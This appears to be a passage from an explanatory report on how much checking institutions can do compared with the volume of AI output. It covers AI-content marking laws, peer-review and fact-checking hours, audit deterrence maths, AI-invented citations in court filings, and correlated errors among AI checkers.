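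A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories on 18 November, of which 103 had signed the section on marking and detection. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney, which makes a well-known image generator, and Elon Musk's xAI were not on the list. Companies outside the code have the same legal duties but must show national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

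California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the European rules. It requires AI providers with at least a million monthly users in the state's reach to offer the public a tool that detects their own content. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a test of thirteen large providers, carried out with WITNESS that month. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator.

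These laws reach companies that can be fined, but someone who runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer can switch off the part that adds the mark, so the people most intent on deceiving will be the least affected. California has gone further than the EU in protecting provenance data after publication. An amendment passed in 2025 forbids large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data that meets established standards and requires them to let users see it, both starting in January 2027. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies to those who provide AI systems and those who publish with them, but not to platforms that merely host the result.

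## How much each institution can check, and what combining them gains

Software can check the signature on a photograph in well under a second, while PolitiFact needs about two working days to check one claim. Most kinds of checking take people's time, so hours are the fairest unit for comparing them.

Peer review uses the most hours by far. In *A billion-dollar donation*, Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) estimated 130.8 million hours for 2020, spent on 21.8 million reviews. They counted 4.7 million published journal articles and estimated that journals had rejected another 3.8 million after review. They assumed three reviews for each accepted paper, two for each rejected one, and six hours per review. They think the true total is higher because no database lists every journal.

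| What people or software check | Items a day | Human time per item | Delay | Who pays | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations added to English Wikipedia | 2,500 | 5 minutes, if anyone opens the source | None to several years | Volunteers | A reliable source seems to support the sentence |
| Claims, by professional fact-checkers | 250 | 16 hours | About 4 days | Platforms, donors, news outlets | The evidence supports the claim |
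| Community Notes that X shows | 310 | 2.4 hours of rating | About 6 hours | Volunteers and X | Raters who usually disagree find the note helpful |
| Journal papers, by peer reviewers | 23,400 | 15 hours | Months | Universities, through salaries | Reviewers found the paper sound and worth publishing |
| References, against bibliographic records | As many as software can look up | 1 hour per flagged reference | Minutes, or weeks if people must look | Libraries, publishers, journals | The work exists as described |
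| Bonds, by rating agencies | 5,800 | Under 5 hours | Up to a year between reviews | Mostly issuers | Default is less likely than for lower grades |
| Signed files, by provenance software | As many as software can read | None | Under a second | Camera makers, software firms, publishers | Nobody has changed the file since the key's holder signed it |
| Formal proofs, by Lean's checkers | 440 as large as the Riemann proof, on one computer | None for the proof, but people must judge the statement | Minutes to a day | Authors and volunteers | The proof establishes the formal statement |

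The daily figures are averages over a longer period. The Wikipedia row counts only citations that editors added through the visual editor, and its five minutes is an assumption. The fact-checking row applies PolitiFact's two days to all fact-checkers, and the bond row assumes one review a year.

Multiplying the number of items by the hours each takes gives about 4,000 hours a day for fact-checking, 750 for Community Notes and 210 for Wikipedia's new citations. The rating agencies' 5,460 analysts supply about 27,000 hours a day, and peer reviewers about 358,000. The total is roughly 390,000 hours a day, more than 90% of it from peer review.

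### How much AI systems write

By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, or 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not disclosed a newer daily figure, although weekly users rose from about 700 million to more than a billion by August 2026. Message volume has probably grown at least as fast, because OpenAI (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Messages to other companies' chatbots add to this total.

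Suppose that only one reply in ten contains a claim worth checking, and that each of those contains just one. The Google overviews that Xu and colleagues broke into separate claims had about 13 each. Even so, there would be 250 million claims to check a day. Checking them would take 20.8 million hours a day at five minutes each, which is only enough time to compare a claim with a source already in hand. The institutions in the table supply less than 2% of those hours, and all the time spent on journal reviewing worldwide in 2020 would cover a little over six days of checking.

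Nobody needs to check all 250 million, because a person who asks for a spreadsheet formula finds out at once whether it works, and many wrong answers do no harm. But the shortfall is so large that a few more fact-checkers or referees would not noticeably reduce it.

### What one check costs

Aczel and colleagues put an American reviewer's time at $69.25 an hour, or about $416 for a six-hour review. *Scientific sinkhole*, which surveyed reviewers, estimated about four hours and $179 per review. The AI review in Litvak's test cost about $0.30, which is 600 to 1,400 times cheaper, but having a person check its comments would add about $115 at the American rate.

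The price of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to *The second half of harness design* (2026). The paper also describes a far deeper check, a project to repeat 193 experiments in cancer biology, which spent an average of $52,574 and 197 weeks on each paper it replicated. The original data were public for only four of the experiments, and no paper described its methods in enough detail to follow. Cheaper models will probably do little to reduce the expense and delay, which come mostly from missing information and laboratory work.

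### Choosing what to check

Checkers who can't check everything can at least start with the claims that matter most, which is triage. One way to rank claims is

priority = people reached × chance of being false × harm per believer ÷ hours to check

The numbers below are invented, and the harm column is in arbitrary units.

| Claim | People reached | Chance it is false | Harm per believer | Hours to check | Priority |
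|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child's drug dose, repeated in chatbot answers | 5,000 | 10% | 200 | 1 | 100,000 |
| A politician's supposed quotation | 1,000,000 | 30% | 1 | 16 | 18,750 |
| The year a band signed with a label | 50,000 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1,000 |

The dose claim ranks first even though it reaches the fewest people. It would rank second if the harm weight were 20 instead of 200, so the ranking is only as reliable as someone's judgement of the harm.

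The reach of a chatbot's claim is harder to measure than that of a public post, because each reply goes to one person. A wrong drug dose in a chatbot's reply matters when thousands of people ask the same question, and only the AI company has the logs that would show how many did. On social media, a liar can post a thousand versions of one story, each with too little reach to rank highly.

*The Verification Bottleneck* proposes ranking scientific claims with prediction markets (in which people bet on whether a result will hold up), statistical thresholds and software that spots anomalies. Each claim would carry a status showing how thorough a check it had passed. For instance, a reader could see that somebody had confirmed a paper's references but had not rerun its analysis.

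Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that peer review of the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS 2026 took 184,000 hours, at two hours a review, and that three-quarters of that time went to papers the conference rejected. Their staged design would start with an AI screen, followed by quick readings of a summary, and only papers that did well in those readings would get full reviews. This would take 3.4 hours per submission instead of six.

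They also simulated what happens if the quick readings are noisier than they assume. With readings three times as noisy as a full review, the design still accepts 85.8% of papers that rank between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% under today's system. A shorter version, at two hours a submission, matches today's system when the assumptions hold but does worse when judgements are twice as noisy, so a conference that uses triage to save as much time as possible has no margin for noisier judgements.

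If papers rejected by the AI screen got no further check, nobody would notice a cutoff set in the wrong place. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore send a random 5% of them, about 300 a year at NeurIPS, on to the next stage. At two hours a paper, this takes about 600 of the design's 104,000 hours, and it shows how many good papers the screen rejects.

### Using one check many times

Fact-checkers already save time by matching new posts to finished verdicts, but professionals have few verdicts to reuse. If each verdict stayed valid for a year, about 91,000 would be available at any time, and each would have to match about 2,700 claims a day to cover the 250 million. A verdict on a famous rumour might match that many, but few people ask a chatbot about the same clause of the same tenancy agreement. Reusing verdicts is more promising for schoolwork, since about a tenth of ChatGPT messages involve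 tutoring and most textbook questions have settled answers.

Journals could save far more hours by reusing reviews than fact-checkers could by reusing checks. Aczel and colleagues estimate that authors submit the average manuscript to two journals before one accepts it, and the new journal normally starts the review again. If journals passed on their reviews with the manuscript, and these replaced one new review, reviewers would save about 28 million hours a year. That is roughly 19 times the hours all professional fact-checkers spend on checks.

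Reusing reviews saves effort, but it would also repeat any mistakes in them. An author whose first reviewer misread the paper now gets a new review elsewhere, and the resubmission tests at NeurIPS and in psychology suggest that a new review often reaches the opposite decision. Reuse suits checks that people rarely get wrong, such as whether a cited work exists.

### Random audits and penalties

A sampling audit means checking a random part of the output thoroughly. It can serve two purposes, and growing volume affects them differently.

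One use of random checks is to measure quality. If a journal checks every reference in 500 random submissions and finds invented ones in 40, about 8% of all its submissions have the problem, with a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points. That margin is nearly the same whether the journal receives 10,000 papers or 10 million, so an institution can keep measuring the quality of what it receives however fast the volume grows.

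The other purpose is deterrence, which works if

q × d × F > G

To deter cheating, the penalty F must exceed G / (q × d), where G is what the cheat gains, q is the chance that somebody checks a given item, and d is the share of violations that the check finds. Suppose an author saves ten hours, worth $700, by letting a chatbot supply references, and the journal audits 5% of submissions and catches 90% of the offenders it audits. The penalty must be worth more than 700 / (0.05 × 0.9), or about $15,600. Rejection may not cost the author that much, but a ban of several years might.

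At three hours and twenty minutes a paper, the audit takes 1,667 hours, compared with 33,333 for checking every paper. If submissions triple and the number of auditors stays the same, the share of papers audited (q) falls to 1.7% and the penalty has to triple to about $46,700.

Auditors must be independent enough to report what they find, as in Gujarat, where a second team repeated a random fifth of the readings. The penalty, F, also has to fall on someone who can't avoid it. A university author can lose their reputation and career, but for an anonymous site of machine-written news, F is close to zero, so no rate of auditing will deter its owner.

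### Invented citations in court

American courts have been catching AI-invented citations since 2023, when a New York judge fined lawyers $5,000 over cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026.

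Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries on 12 October. Lawyers were involved in 4 entries from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 so far from 2026, a pace of about 460 for the full year. Of the 587 entries involving a lawyer, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. Many of the others ended in a warning.

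These figures allow a rough test of the formula. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, and it takes five minutes to confirm that each one exists. At $300 an hour, skipping the check saves the lawyer $500. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, asked eight generations of ChatGPT to draft legal documents, and GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, about 74% of 20-citation briefs would contain at least one invented citation. A lawyer who is caught has a 27% chance of a monetary penalty, so the expected penalty is about $800. With a 74% chance that the brief contains an invented citation, monetary penalties alone would outweigh the $500 saved only if courts caught about five in six of the bad briefs.

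Professional sanctions reduce the share of bad briefs that courts need to notice. If a sanction costs a lawyer an average of $20,000 in lost work, which is a guess, courts would need to notice only about one bad brief in seven. They may well notice more, because the opposing lawyer has a strong motive to look up every case, whereas journals have nobody in that position.

Even so, the count keeps rising, and Liu and colleagues quote a judge who found that lighter sanctions had not deterred such conduct. But a rising count is weak evidence that penalties fail, because nobody knows how many filings use AI and courts are also checking more closely. Lawyers could be making fewer mistakes per AI-assisted brief while the total grows.

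Heavier fines also can't deter people who don't know they are taking a risk. People representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries. Many of them don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, and they lack the commercial databases that would reveal it.

Liu and colleagues point out that checking gets harder even when models invent fewer citations, because newer models put more citations in each document and choose less famous cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 citations from other sources, compared with 105 for one version of GPT-4o. Both V and c are therefore rising in the formula V × c ≤ K. The models in this test are now old, and a lawyer using a current one with access to a legal database should get fewer invented citations.

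### Two checks in a row

A second check doesn't always catch what the first one missed. According to Charlotin's database, both the prosecutor and the judge used AI in a Georgia case of May 2026, which involved two invented authorities and two misrepresented ones. The state's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order.

The gain from a second check depends on whether the two checks fail on the same items. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic. If f₁ and f₂ are the false pass rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

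share of unsound items that pass both = f₁f₂ + ρ × √(f₁(1 − f₁)) × √(f₂(1 − f₂))

If two checks each pass 20% of false claims, the share that passes both is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. That share is 4% if the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and 12% if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is 1, the second check makes the same mistakes as the first, so 20% still get through.

Suppose the journal that receives 900 sound papers and 2,100 unsound ones, and whose check passes 80% of the sound papers and 20% of the unsound ones, adds a second check of the same quality. Suppose also that the two checks' wrongful rejections are as strongly correlated as their false passes.

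| Checks | Unsound papers that pass | Sound papers that pass | Unsound share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 420 | 720 | 37% |
| Two, with unrelated errors | 84 | 576 | 13% |
| Two, with errors correlated at 0.5 | 252 | 648 | 28% |

An editor who assumes that the errors are unrelated expects 13%, but the actual figure is 28%. The additional check still helps, though much less than the editor expects.

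### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies the same task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had already labelled each item. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

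Adding similar models to the panel can't raise its effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimous and wrong.

If two checks each pass 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the formula gives a combined false pass rate of 10%. So a second AI checker would roughly halve the false passes, while one with independent errors would cut them to a fifth.

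Choosing a second model from another company helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge the same true and false statements, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Errors correlated at 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. But two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false statements, compared with 8.9% for two from different families. The models' individual accuracy mattered about as much as the overlap in their errors, so a more accurate checker from the same company can be a better choice than a less accurate one from another company.

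Other tests also found that models share errors, which can limit the gain from combining them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was hard to know which one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some high-confidence wrong answers, but its sample was only 46 questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that every model failed on 5.2% of one set of mathematics problems, so no voting scheme could have solved them. Among 130 graduate science questions, there were none that every model got wrong.

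Most of these models have since been replaced. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes may overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they agreed when both were wrong. If two checkers have the same false pass rate f, and the correlation between their false passes is ρ, each also passes a share f + ρ(1 − f) of the other's false passes. With f at 5% and ρ at 0.39, that share is 42%. If ρ stays the same, lowering f toward zero only reduces the share to about 39%.

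This supports the warning from Catalini and colleagues that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence", though the second check still has some value. Most of the confidence is false only if someone multiplies the two error rates as though the errors were unrelated. These experiments had models judge fixed statements, so the overlap in errors may be even larger when one model checks text that another wrote. People can have the same problem when they consult two websites that copied the same Wikipedia article.

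Gorbett and colleagues offer an easy way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester asks two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one, and if both models accept both, they share an error. The test can't detect a model that is consistently wrong. It also works worst on the checkers people most want to use, because better models contradict themselves less.

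### What AI checkers find that people miss

The case for AI checkers is that they share more errors with one another than with people. Liu and colleagues planted false citations in excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs that lawyers had filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT. The AI agent that searched for them also reported more than ten citation mistakes that the lawyers themselves had made, in briefs that opponents and court staff had strong reason to read closely.

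The tests with planted errors in research papers suggest a similar gain. Reviewers for the *BMJ* missed about 70% of the errors, and GPT-5.5 missed 29% in Litvak's test. Together, a person and a model with those rates would miss about 20% of errors if their misses were independent, and 29% if the person also missed every error the model missed. The true figure is probably in between, and even 29% is far better than the person alone. The two tests used different papers and different kinds of error, so these figures are only a rough guide.

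People still have to sort out the false alarms. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted legal errors, but only 40.8% of its alarms were correct. Claude Opus 4.8, working through Anthropic's programming agent, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its alarms were correct. A court clerk with time to check might prefer GPT-5's longer list, while a judge with a full docket would want Claude's. About a quarter of the citations in the test were faulty. Ordinary filings have fewer faulty citations, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

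Poor access to records caused some of the errors, and a better model alone can't fix that. The test included 132 genuine citations that a search of CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5, which more often looked elsewhere before deciding, flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 also caught only about half of the wrong page references, because the official page numbers for many cases are available only in commercial databases, some of which charge up to $100 a query. Canada publishes court judgments in one free national database, and a Canadian tribunal has said that checking whether a cited case exists takes "a simple search".
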